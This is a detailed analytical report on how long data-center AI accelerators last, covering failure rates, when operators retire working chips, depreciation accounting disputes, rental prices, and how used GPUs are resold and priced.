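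A larger study, *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), supports the view that few individual chips go bad. It covered 10,693 GPUs of the A100's generation on three supercomputers, including Delta. On each machine, fewer than 0.53% of the GPUs had any double-bit errors, which the memory can detect but not correct, during the 259 to 388 days of logs. But a few bad chips can produce an enormous number of errors, and the rate of double-bit errors was about 2,600 times as high on the worst machine as on Delta.

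### Early failures, age and heat

Reliability engineers often describe failures with a "bathtub" curve. The failure rate is high at first, while defective units break, then low for some years, then high again as parts wear out. Errors on Delta followed the first part of this curve. During testing, before regular users arrived, the system had a critical error every 0.15 hours on average. Afterward, the A100s had one every 1.4 hours.

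The six replacements don't include any made during that testing. An early version of the study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), found double-bit errors on six of 848 GPUs, mostly during testing, and inferred that staff had probably replaced those GPUs. That would be a one-time loss of 0.7%, nearly as much as two years of A100 replacements at the later rate.

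Delta's records are too short to show wear. The best evidence of wear comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran 18,688 older Nvidia GPUs from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018) reports that Titan at first had one failure a week, or about 0.3% of the GPUs a year, where the laboratory had expected one a day. Failures began to climb in the second half of 2015, and at the peak Titan lost an average of 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU. At that rate, Titan would have lost 23% of its nodes in a year.

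A manufacturing defect on the board caused the failures, and the GPU chip was sound. Staff couldn't easily repair the defective part, so they replaced whole boards, about 9,500 by July 2017. Many of the replaced boards still worked, but Nvidia's model predicted that they would fail soon because of their age and heat exposure.

Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, followed the 19,319 GPU boards that Oak Ridge first installed in its Titan supercomputer before 2016. They counted 4,220 failures, or 22%, and failures peaked when boards were about three and a half years old. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, put the combined running time of all Titan's GPUs at more than 100,000 years. Few of the newer boards failed, so dividing the failures by that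 running time gives an average of roughly four per 100 GPU-years over Titan's whole life. The rate would have been higher without the early replacements.

An analyst with only Titan's first two years of data would have expected nearly all of its boards to last. Most H100s and Blackwells are still younger than Titan's boards were when failures peaked. They may not have a similar defect, but low failure rates in their first years can't rule one out.

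Heat shortened the lives of Titan's boards. Those highest in a cabinet, where it was hottest, failed sooner and more often. *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis, also found lower survival in the top cage than in the bottom one. Zhu and colleagues found no strong link between memory errors and temperature, power or load, but the two results are compatible because a flipped bit in memory and a failing resistor on the board have different causes. Repeated heating and cooling can also loosen the contact between a GPU and its server, a fault that technicians may be able to fix without replacing anything.

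There is less evidence on the effect of load. Delta's staff noticed that errors in the A100's system processor tended to coincide with demanding machine-learning tests, but a reset or reboot usually clears those errors. It is still unclear how much faster a GPU wears out when it runs at full load for years.

### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

No fleet with good records has lost GPUs as fast as one widely repeated claim implies. The claim, attributed to an unnamed Google architect, is that data-center GPUs last only one to three years because training and serving AI models keeps them hot and busy almost all the time. Delta replaced four of its 448 A100s during the study. If their average life were three years and failures were random, it would have lost about 250. Even if every interruption behind the 9% figure had destroyed a different GPU, three quarters of Meta's GPUs would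 still work after three years.

Older machines lasted longer too. According to Titan's operations manager in HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019), its components were seven years old when it closed, although about half of the GPUs were much newer replacements. The blogger Sean Goedecke points to Titan's successor, Summit, which ran more than 27,000 Nvidia GPUs from 2018 to 2024. He found no sign that Oak Ridge had bought a second set, but the laboratory may have replaced some without announcing it. He also cites an anonymous comment that fewer than 20% of the GPUs in a university cluster failed in six years, which would be under 4% a year.

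The supercomputers were used less intensively than commercial training clusters, so these comparisons don't prove that a GPU under constant load will last six years. But Meta's GPUs were under heavy load, and their interruption rates are still far too low for a lifespan of one to three years. The architect may have meant how long a GPU is profitable to keep rather than how long it works.

### Spares and warranty replacements

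Large training jobs usually need all of their GPUs at once, so operators keep spares. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an openly documented language model on 60 servers, with four more in reserve because hardware trouble came up almost every week. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on all 608 of Delta's H100s and found that it would need 31 more GPUs, or 5%, to be available 99.9% of the time. An early version of their paper had projected 5–20%. The spares cover servers that are down for a couple of hours, so the 5% is not a rate of permanent failure. If recovery took five minutes instead of 2.2 hours, a 2% reserve would be enough.

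Warranty replacements raise the number of boards shipped but not the number sold. If the manufacturer had replaced the 18 boards scrapped in the Norwegian example, an estimate based on revenue, like Epoch AI's, would count the 1,000 chips sold and leave out the 18 replacements. Subtracting the 18 dead boards would then give 982 surviving chips instead of the correct 1,000. An analyst who starts from revenue should therefore subtract only the failures that the manufacturer didn't cover, mostly those after the warranty ends, while one who starts from factory output or serial numbers should subtract all failures. Smuggled chips probably have no usable warranty, so even early failures would count as losses.

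Min and colleagues had records of more than 30,000 GPUs from Titan, a machine with 18,688 GPU positions, so a count of serial numbers would have overstated its size by at least 60%. Replacements get harder to find as a model ages. Nvidia had stopped making Titan's boards by the time they began to fail in large numbers, and Oak Ridge could replace only about half.

### A range for the annual loss rate

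For chips that have passed their initial tests, reasonable annual rates of permanent failure are 0.5%, 2% and 5%. These rates exclude working chips that owners retire and don't account for warranty replacements. The table shows the share of a cohort that would still work at each age, and the share of all computing power ever sold that would still work if sales grow 2.5-fold a year. The last row counts every interruption in the 9% figure as a permanent GPU failure.

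| Annual loss rate | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years | Of all computing power ever sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 0.5% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Middle, 2% | 96% | 92% | 89% | 98% |
| High, 5% | 90% | 81% | 74% | 95% |
| For comparison, 9% | 83% | 69% | 57% | 91% |

Only the low rate is close to measured values. It lies between Delta's rates for A100s and H100s and suits GPUs with good cooling and a moderate load.

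The middle rate of 2% a year is mostly a judgment. Commercial GPUs are used more heavily than Delta's, so their loss rate is probably higher. Meta's recent job had about 3.2 GPU and memory interruptions a year per 100 GPUs, and the loss rate would be 2% if somewhat more than half of those involved a permanent board failure. Nobody outside Meta knows the real fraction. The 2% rate is also within the range consistent with Delta's H100 data.

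The high rate is also a judgment, though Titan's average of about 4% shows that a large fleet can come close to it. The high rate would also fit the Llama 3 data if a little over half of those interruptions had each destroyed a GPU. For a national estimate, 2% is a sensible starting point, with the low and high rates as limits. The high rate deserves more weight for chips that are more than three years old or that run in hot, poorly maintained sites.

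None of the three rates would describe a batch with a serious defect. Failures of Titan's boards rose from about 0.3% a year to more than 20% at the peak. An analyst who learned of a similar fault in one model would need a separate survival curve for that cohort.

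## When data-center operators replace working chips

If 2% of accelerators fail permanently each year, about 89% of a cohort still works after six years. Owners will therefore switch off far more working chips than breakdowns destroy, so the number of old chips in service depends mostly on when owners switch them off.

The price an owner paid for a chip shouldn't affect the decision to keep running it, because switching the chip off won't bring the money back. The decision should depend on how much the chip can still earn, what it costs to run, and sometimes what a newer chip could earn in its place.

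### The replacement rule

An operator with spare power and space should keep an old chip as long as

r > c

Here r is the chip's hourly rental income, and c is the hourly cost the operator would avoid by switching the chip off, mostly electricity, cooling and space. A company that uses its own chips can take r to be the rent it would otherwise pay.

When power is scarce, an old chip uses electricity that a new one could use. If one new chip draws as much power as n old ones, replacement pays when

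r(new) − c(new) − k > n × [r(old) − c(old)]

The extra term k is the new chip's purchase cost divided by the hours the operator expects to use it. The old chips have no such term because their owner has already paid for them. Money from selling the old chips favors replacement, while the cost of refitting the building and the rent lost during the swap count against it.

### An H100 in September 2026

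This worked example uses rents from Ornn, a trading platform for computing time. Ornn put the hourly rent on 7 September at $3.28 for an H100 and $6.75 for a Blackwell B200, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026).

The plug-in version of the H100 draws 350 watts, according to the price tracker *NVIDIA H100 PCIe rental price per hour* (2026). The version in eight-chip servers can draw 700 watts. With a share of the server, network and cooling included, 1.4 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable assumption. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 11 cents an hour. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, puts the total cash cost of running an H100 at about 40 cents an hour, so most of that must go to space and other services.

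An operator with spare power is clearly better off keeping a working H100 running. A chip that is always rented brings in $3.28 an hour and costs $0.40 an hour to run, leaving $2.88. Switching it off would make sense only if its rent fell by at least 88% or electricity cost more than $2 per kilowatt-hour.

When power is scarce, the choice between keeping and replacing working chips is much closer. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300s, or 2.1 kilowatts each. If a B200 needs the same amount, it uses as much power as one and a half H100s. The table assumes that running costs rise in proportion to power use.

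| Per hour, from 2.1 kilowatts | 1.5 H100s | One B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $4.92 | $6.75 |
| Running cost | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Left over, before any purchase cost | $4.32 | $6.15 |

The B200 brings in $1.83 more an hour, so replacement pays only if owning the B200 costs less than that. If it costs $60,000, including its share of the server and network, that is $1.37 an hour over five years of continuous use, and the operator should replace the H100s. Over three years it is $2.28 an hour, and the operator should keep them. Interest at 10% a year would raise the five-year figure to about $1.81, leaving almost no gain.

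So an operator who expects new chips to become obsolete quickly has a reason to keep old ones. The result also depends on rents. At Ornn's H100 rent of $2.69 a month earlier, and with the B200 still at $6.75, the B200's advantage would have been about $2.70 an hour, enough to justify replacement even with a three-year life.

In September, customers paid only 37% more per kilowatt for B200s, which are Blackwell chips, than for the older H100s. Some critics think scarce power will force old chips out whatever they rent for. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argues in *AI Chip Lifespans* that Blackwell chips are roughly 25 times as efficient as H100s, so H100s will become uneconomical in data centers short of power. The 25-fold figure may be right for some kinds of work, but the average customer evidently doesn't value the difference that highly.

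New chips also can't always go where the old ones were. Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that they may need new buildings, power equipment and cooling. An operator whose hall can't cool Blackwells may keep its H100s for years, even if power is scarce elsewhere.

### How long companies say their servers last

Analysts lack records of actual replacements, so they often turn to company accounts. A company that buys a $40,000 chip spreads the reported cost over the chip's "useful life", a practice called depreciation. The annual expense is $10,000 over four years or $6,667 over six, so a longer useful life raises reported profits in the early years.

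*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) explains that under both American and international accounting rules, useful life is how long the company itself expects to use the equipment. Two companies can therefore assign different useful lives to identical servers and both be right. If one plans to sell its servers after three years, it should spread their cost, minus the expected sale price, over those three years.

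| Company | Useful life of servers and network equipment | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | Cut from six years to five for some equipment from January 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | An extension from July 2026 applies to buildings |
| Alphabet | 6 years | Lengthened in 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Lengthened from five years in January 2025 |

Amazon's figures are from its annual report for 2025, which edgar.tools reproduces. Amazon had lengthened the life of its servers from five years to six a year before the cut. In the report's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, Amazon attributes the cut to the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. The shorter life added $1.4 billion to its depreciation in 2025. According to Cooper, Amazon also took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it decided to retire early.

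Meta moved in the opposite direction in the same month, extending the assumed useful life of its servers from 5 to 5.5 years. Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* reports that the extension reduced Meta's 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its profit by about $1.00 a share.

Microsoft gives its range in its annual report for the year to June 2026. Its later change from 15 years to 25 applies to data centers and offices, not chips, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026). The six-year figure for Alphabet, Google's parent company, comes from *Big tech’s $680bn buy-now-book-later problem*, in which Elder complains that Alphabet explains very little about its depreciation.

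These depreciation periods also cover ordinary servers and network switches, which may last longer than accelerators. A chip can keep working after its book value reaches zero.

### The dispute over depreciation

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of inflating their profits by exaggerating how long their chips last. He called this "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" and estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Ma, 2025, *What happens to old AI chips?*). Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year. Burry expects chips to last two or three years, and Kshirsagar agrees.

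Nvidia replied that four to six years matches real-world evidence, AFP reports. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100s sold six years earlier were still fully used, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Nvidia has an obvious interest in the answer, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made conflicting statements. In March 2025, when Nvidia was selling Blackwells, he said there were "not many" circumstances in which the older Hopper chips were fine. By September 2026 he was describing Nvidia's computing hardware as a durable, productive asset in high demand among renters.

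According to Ma, the research firm Alpine Macro gave three other reasons to expect chips to have long lives. New software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Demand is growing for inference (running a finished model for its users), which often doesn't need the newest chips. And buyers in China want almost any chip they can get, including through the black market.

In *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, Ornn finds that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on rented chips, so this saving gives customers a reason to rent older hardware. Ornn sells data on chip rental prices and therefore benefits from interest in the market.

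Cooper thinks Burry has found a real problem but misidentified its cause. A company that assumes too long a life for its equipment will eventually have to report a loss, as Amazon did with its early retirements, so managers have some reason to be realistic. The accounts may still show too little depreciation in the early years, because American rules don't require a company to depreciate the parts of a large asset separately.

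Zeoli's objection is about timing. He estimates that an H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023 would earn $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second, $14,700 in its third and about $12,000 in each of the next three. The chip would earn about half of its six-year total in the first two years, while depreciation stays at $6,667 a year. Reported profits can therefore be too high early on even if the chip lasts six years.

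Rajgopal, an accounting scholar, warns that an old chip can still work even if the accounts are wrong or the investment didn't pay off. Much of Burry's case could therefore be true without changing a national chip count. The count would change only if he is right that companies will stop using chips after two or three years.

### Testing the claim against rents

A100s and early H100s still earn several times their running costs, whereas the claim above implies that they would by now earn too little to be worth running. The prices below, in dollars per chip per hour, are from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The contract column covers the middle half of surveyed prices.

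| Period | H100, composite index | H100, one-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 2.20–2.50 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 3.60 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |

The composite index fell by 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, while the midpoint of the contract range fell by about 43%. Contract prices matter more here because most rented capacity is under contract for six months or longer. Kshirsagar's figure of a 70% fall, from over $8 an hour to about $2.50, starts from the peak of a shortage.

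Contract rents then rose almost 40% in five months. SemiAnalysis attributes this to a surge in demand from AI companies and to more expensive memory, which led server makers to raise prices and some operators to delay new data centers. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates agreed two or three years earlier, and others signed up for four more years. Mike Intrator, head of the cloud company CoreWeave, said the company had immediately rebooked one batch of H100s at 95% of the original price.

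In mid-October 2026, the rental price of an H100 was $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised median is based on only 36 listings. In the worked example, a rent of $2.74 would still leave $2.34 an hour after running costs.

The A100 is a better test because it is older. Zeoli finds that it rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, six years after Amazon's cloud launched it at $4.10. Running it costs about 40 cents an hour, including 5 cents for power. In August 2026 CoreWeave disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the model came out.

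A shortage favors old chips, so these high rents don't show what would happen if supply caught up with demand. Kshirsagar expects a glut, in which each new generation arrives before buyers have absorbed the last. Rents from before the 2026 shortage provide a partial test. In December 2025, Kshirsagar judged that rents had collapsed to running costs plus a small margin, and put them at $2.10 for the H100 and $1.35 for the A100. But by Zeoli's estimate, those rents were about five times the H100's running costs and three times the A100's, so only operators short of power had a reason to retire the chips.

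A glut would make many owners retire their chips at about the same time, regardless of the chips' ages. A survival curve based on age alone cannot predict this, so an analyst should check current chip rental prices before applying one.

### From frontier training to the end of service

A chip usually stops training the most advanced models long before its owner retires it. Epoch AI measures how long a chip design is used for frontier training, from the design's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that was among the ten largest by training computation when published. The median is 3.9 years for five designs starting with Nvidia's 2017 V100, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. For seven earlier designs, the median is 2.6 years.

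Epoch AI leaves out designs used to train a frontier model within the previous seven months, since companies may use them again. This probably biases the median downward, because the designs used for the longest time are the most likely to still be in use. Publication can also come months after training ends, which biases the median slightly upward.

The measure applies to designs, and most individual chips spend less time on frontier training. At the median, a chip bought two years after its design came out would have less than two years of frontier training left. Designs can be used for longer to train smaller models. Among all the models Epoch AI considers notable, one design was still in use 6.5 years after its release.

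Cloud companies' withdrawals of old services show how long chips can go on working after that. Zeoli gives these dates and ages:

| Chip | Withdrawal | Age according to Zeoli |
|---|---|---|
| K80 | Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure, both earlier than the withdrawals below | About 7 years |
| V100 | Azure, September 2025 | 8 years |
| P100 | Google Cloud, 21 September 2026 | 9 years |

He adds that none of these chips were replaced because they had stopped working. Software may have been one reason. In August 2025 Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from the new version of CUDA, the software that most AI programs need to run on its chips. Existing programs can keep using the old version, but new programs may not work with it.

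The ages in the table are only a rough guide to how long operators kept individual chips. Nvidia released the P100 in 2016, so the design was really about ten years old, and Zeoli may have counted from when Google began renting it out. Individual chips were often younger than their design. A V100 that Microsoft installed in 2020 would have been five years old when Azure withdrew the service. A withdrawal date also shows only when the last chips in a fleet were retired, and the company may have removed many of the others years earlier.

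Statements that old chips are still running have a similar weakness, because they don't show how many have been retired. Alphabet's infrastructure chief said in October 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully used, but a company could say the same after scrapping 90% of them. Kress's remark about A100s also omits how many are left.

The evidence suggests that companies keep chips longer than the average of about four and a half years in the earlier survival curves. An average of six years before the first owner retires a chip seems reasonable, with four and eight as limits. A Weibull curve with k = 4.5 and λ = 6.5 has that average, and leaves 89% of chips unretired after four years, 50% after six and 8% after eight. If 2% of chips also fail permanently each year, 82% are still in service after four years and 44% after six.

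The new retirement curve is a judgment based on a few old and fairly small fleets, whose owners had less reason to worry about power. The choice of curve has the largest effect on estimates for countries that have stopped buying chips. Under the new curve, 89–97% of three- to four-year-old chips, such as the A800s and H800s that China bought legally, have not yet been retired, compared with 69–90% under the earlier Weibull curve.

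### Where replaced chips go

A chip retired from one job may still be used for another. According to Kshirsagar, Nvidia points to a secondary market in which older chips are reused for inference, general high-performance computing and other tasks at different kinds of data centers. An owner can also move a chip to less demanding work without selling it, in which case the chip stays in the national count. The analyst Jon Peddie told AFP that a chip from 2023 could handle "second-tier problems" or serve as a backup, although a backup may be idle most of the time.

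| Route | Chips in service | Existing stock in the country | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse by the same owner | No change | No change | Occasional remarks by executives |
| Storage | Falls | No change | Almost none |
| Sale within the country | Falls until the buyer installs the chip | No change | Dealers' listings, rarely with the seller's name |
| Sale abroad | Falls | Falls | Customs totals that mix accelerators with other goods |
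| Return to a leasing company | Falls until someone else uses the chip | No change, unless it goes abroad | Lease totals in dollars |
| Removal of parts | Falls | Falls if nobody can repair the board | Recyclers' private records |
| Destruction | Falls | Falls | Certificates that owners seldom publish |

Leasing complicates the accounting for chips as well as their route to the next user. Microsoft depreciates equipment over its useful life or the lease term, whichever is shorter, so the lease can determine a chip's accounting life even if the chip will go on to another user. Lenders can also end up with chips, because some loans use them as collateral, according to AFP. Zeoli says such loans usually run for three to five years. If a borrower went bankrupt, thousands of chips could change hands at once, and court filings might reveal more about them than an ordinary sale would.

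Company accounts record retirements mainly in dollars. Meta's servers and network assets had cost $68.4 billion at the end of 2024 and $98.0 billion a year later, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. The $29.6 billion increase is what Meta added minus what it removed, so it doesn't show how much Meta retired. Meta could have bought about $30 billion of equipment and retired almost none, or bought about $40 billion and retired $10 billion. Rajgopal says that Meta never sells its chips. If that is true, the chips it removed are in storage, dismantled or destroyed, unless Meta had leased them.

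Amazon's $920 million charge is more specific because it concerns equipment the company had decided to retire. If the whole charge was for remaining book value and the equipment was halfway through its accounting life, the equipment would have cost about $1.8 billion new. That would buy about 46,000 accelerators at $40,000 each, but the charge may have been entirely for ordinary servers without accelerators.

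Cloud withdrawal notices give the chip model and the exact date a service ends, but not what happens to the chips afterward. After its V100 service ended in September 2025, Microsoft could have moved the chips to internal work, stored them, sold them or had them shredded. A year later, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* still listed V100s for rent, from about 5 cents an hour. Some of them may once have been Microsoft's, but a rental listing doesn't include a chip's serial number or previous owner.

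## How used accelerators are bought and sold

Businesses mostly buy used accelerators in complete eight-GPU servers, as they would new ones. They buy them through recyclers, dealers and online marketplaces, which advertise prices but rarely publish how many chips they have sold.

### From one rack to the next

Suppose a cloud company decides to sell an H100 server. Technicians unplug it, remove it from the rack and update the company's asset register. GPU memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but customers' data may still be on the server's disks. An IT asset disposition (ITAD) firm, which clears out old computer equipment, wipes or shreds the disks. *NVIDIA H100, A100, H200, L40S buyback Singapore*, an advertisement by the dealer Maxicom, offers wiping to a US government standard and a certificate of destruction for each job.

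The next step is testing. A GPU board stores a count of its memory errors, but its working hours and past temperatures come from the seller's monitoring logs, if there are any. Dealers therefore run the server under load. Carmen Li, who heads the marketplace Compute Exchange, says in theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that a three-year-old machine may no longer match its specifications. Her company gives buyers independent measurements of computing speed, memory bandwidth and the effects of heat.

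Test results help the dealer grade the server. "Used" normally means as is, while "refurbished" means that someone has tested the machine and perhaps added a warranty. Refurbished H100s sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more, according to *Used GPUs for AI* by Philpot, marketing director of the computing hardware trader Luxor. A buyer usually gets a price by requesting offers and comparing them. *The market behind AI hardware*, in which the marketplace Stoa describes its own business, lists region, quantity, delivery date, financing and urgency among the factors that change the price of the same chip.

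The dealer may also split the server. Its eight GPUs sit on one baseboard, which can be sold without the rest. Server memory became much more expensive in late 2025 and early 2026, so a dealer might earn more by selling the memory separately. But complete eight-GPU servers sell about four times as fast as single plug-in cards, according to Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), because the buyer of a single card also needs a compatible server.

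Finally, the dealer ships the server, and the buyer inspects it and connects it to power, cooling and a network. The server needs about 11 kilowatts, based on the 1.4 kilowatts per H100 assumed earlier. A buyer without a suitable room may have to store it for months.

Some accelerators are sold without being moved, so these sales leave no shipping record. Barkr, which values hardware for lenders, finds that a server in a working data center with secure power is worth more than the same server in a warehouse. Nodestream (2026), an American hardware broker, plans to sell GPUs that are already in racks.

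### Sellers, dealers and buyers

Philpot names the large cloud companies as the main source of used GPUs. Others come from businesses that have abandoned AI projects and from Bitcoin miners leaving the GPU business. Large AI laboratories also replace hardware, according to IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026). Dealers provide more information about this supply than the cloud companies do.

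A single lot can be very large. In October 2026, the IT vendor Core 4 Solutions offered 300 decommissioned racks on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. The racks held 9,600 A100s, so the asking price was about $6,200 per GPU, including the rest of the equipment.

Under a $5 billion loan signed in June 2025, lenders may take over the 200,000-GPU Colossus cluster near Memphis if its owner, Elon Musk's xAI, defaults. They could then rent it to other AI companies until they had recovered their money, according to McNulty (2026) in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*. The chips would stay where they were. A lender that sold quickly instead would probably get a lower price. A simplified example in lesbarclays's *Collateralized Chip Obligations (CCOs)* values an H100 at $25,000 to $30,000 in a normal sale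 and $20,000 to $25,000 in one that must close within 30 to 90 days. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes investors' worries about the debts of neoclouds, the younger companies that specialize in renting out GPUs.

Several kinds of business operate between sellers and buyers. IT asset disposition (ITAD) firms such as Procurri and Bitpro buy retired equipment, test it and resell it. Resellers such as Alta Technologies keep their own stock, while brokers match buyers with sellers. Dell, HPE and Supermicro sell refurbished servers with warranties of one to two years, typically for 30–40% less than new ones, according to Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets*.

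The main buyers are neoclouds, followed by smaller companies and research institutions. Writing for Princeton CITP in December 2025, Kshirsagar doubted that there were enough buyers. He argued that only companies with power, cooling and expertise can use these servers, so the likely buyers are largely the same companies that have chips to sell. The 2026 shortage has eased that problem for now.

### Compute Exchange

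Compute Exchange opened its marketplace for used and refurbished GPUs on 17 July 2026. The company already helped customers reserve computing time from more than 100 providers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), a buyer describes the hardware it wants, and the company finds a qualified supplier and helps with transport and closing the sale. SiliconANGLE reports that by September, buyers could also browse inventory and compare prices, specifications and locations.

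The company owns no hardware and charges a fee on each transaction. It says some requests have been for tens of thousands of GPUs, but these are not completed sales, and a buyer who sent the same request to three marketplaces would be counted three times in a combined total. Li also founded Silicon Data, which publishes GPU price indices, so the same person runs a marketplace and a company whose data people use to value GPUs.

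### A cluster of discarded V100s

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) bought 128 used V100s and ran them for a year to see what happens to a generation that cloud companies no longer want. The rest of the system, including the processors, motherboards and network cards, was also second-hand. They paid $215 per GPU in May 2024 and $170 in July. By March 2026, after several waves of retirements, the price had fallen to $50–60. The whole system cost about $32,000 in 2024 and would have cost $22,000 in March 2026, when a new server with eight B200s cost $600,000.

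Cao and colleagues also fitted a curve to prices from eBay listings:

P(t) = P₀ × exp[−(t/τ)^β]

This is the Weibull formula again, with price in place of the number of surviving chips. P₀ is the launch price, t is the age in months, and τ and β correspond to λ and k.

| | V100, 16 GB | A100, 40 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Launch price | $10,000 (May 2018) | $12,000 (May 2020) |
| τ | 48.3 months | 61.7 months |
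| β | 2.43 | 4.66 |
| Price in March 2026 | $60 | $1,900 |

Both curves fit almost perfectly, probably because there are few data points. Bulk prices are available only once a model is three or four years old and cloud companies start to sell it. The A100 curve has already proved too low as a forecast, since it implies a price of about $1,000 in August 2026, when a Reddit user cited by IntuitionLabs reported eBay prices of $2,000 to $4,000.

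The cluster's performance helps explain why V100s are so cheap. It was 3.6 times as fast as a single B200 when running a small language model with long inputs, but only 4% as fast as eight B200s when running a model about nine times larger. With the larger model, it used 20 cents of power per million tokens (word fragments) at American electricity prices. Second-hand H100s could do the same work for 9 cents, including their purchase price spread over three years, so V100s would be more expensive for that job even if they were free. The real difference may be larger, since the published costs imply that each V100 used only about 70 watts, far below its 300-watt rating. Small buyers can still make good use of V100s if they run small models and have cheap electricity.

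The old GPUs proved reliable. A reset or restart fixed 50 of the year's 58 incidents. The other eight required new parts: five processors, two network cards and one GPU. Cao and colleagues calculate a failure rate of 6.25% from all eight, but the rate for GPUs alone was 0.8%. One failure is too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could be as high as 4%. The researchers had stress-tested the GPUs before installation and removed unsuitable ones, so an untested batch would probably do worse.

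For about the price of one used H100, a university department could buy a cluster of 128 V100s that its government would have to declare under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A V100 has about an eighth of an H100's 16-bit speed, so the cluster equals 16.2 H100s by the draft's definition, just above its threshold for registration. However, slow connections between the GPUs make the cluster poorly suited to training.

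### Why published prices conflict

Luxor's price-tracking site collects advertised prices for complete eight-GPU servers. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* stresses that these are asking prices. The most expensive refurbished H100 server is listed at 1.73 times the price of the cheapest. The table compares the site's median prices with other published figures, converted to dollars per GPU.

| H100s on offer | Price per GPU | Type of price | Source |
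|---|---|---|---|
| New server | $40,555 | Median asking price | Hashrate Index |
| Refurbished server | $30,750 | Median asking price | Hashrate Index |
| Used GPU | $25,000–30,000 | Range from listings and private sales | Barkr |
| Used server module | $22,000–27,000 | Compute Exchange's range, from dealers' quotes | IntuitionLabs |
| New baseboard without a server | $22,375 | One asking price | Hashrate Index |
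| Used server | $18,750–22,500 | Trade estimate | Philpot |
| Three unused modules from a private seller | $18,000 | One asking price | IntuitionLabs |
| Used plug-in card | $16,000–20,000 | Compute Exchange's range, from dealers' quotes | IntuitionLabs |

Much of the disagreement over prices comes from comparing different goods. A server's price includes processors, memory and disks, so a new baseboard can cost less per GPU than a refurbished server. Memory size also affects price, even among chips of the same generation. Cao and colleagues put a used A100 at $1,900 with 40 gigabytes and $5,800 with 80.

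Sale prices are much harder to find than asking prices. Philpot warns that private deals can close well below publicly listed prices, and IntuitionLabs could not retrieve eBay's record of completed sales. An asking price can also stay online long after buyers have rejected it.

Published prices for used A100s conflict, and the difference remains unexplained. In April 2026 Barkr put them at $10,000 to $15,000, while Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) gave $2,800 to $4,500. Neither source specifies how much memory the chips had. Both companies have a commercial interest in this market.

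Even the lowest H100 price in the table is about 40% of the price in a new server. That is a loss of about 60%, less than the 85 to 90% that Luria warned of within three to four years. Cao and colleagues' price for the 40-gigabyte A100 does reflect a loss that large, but that chip was almost six years old.

### How a quality-adjusted index works

An average price can rise even when nothing has become more expensive. If dealers sell three A100s at $10,000 each and one H100 at $30,000, the average is $15,000. If they sell one A100 and three H100s the next month at the same prices, the average is $25,000.

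Barkr avoids this with a hedonic regression, a statistical method that separates changes in price from changes in the goods sold. A simple version for GPUs is

ln(price) = model effect + month effect + random variation

The model effect absorbs the permanent difference between an A100 and an H100. The month effect is the price change common to all models, and the index is

100 × exp(this month's effect − July 2024's effect)

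In the example above, the index would stay at 100. Barkr's real index was 118.2 in March 2026, so a GPU of a given model cost about 18% more than in July 2024.

The index combines public listings with private transactions, so a change in the mix could move it even if sale prices stayed the same. An index that adjusts only for the model would treat a one-year-old H100 and a three-year-old one as the same product. A common trend can also hide large differences between models. Over the same 20 months, the V100s in Cao and colleagues' study lost about two thirds of their value.

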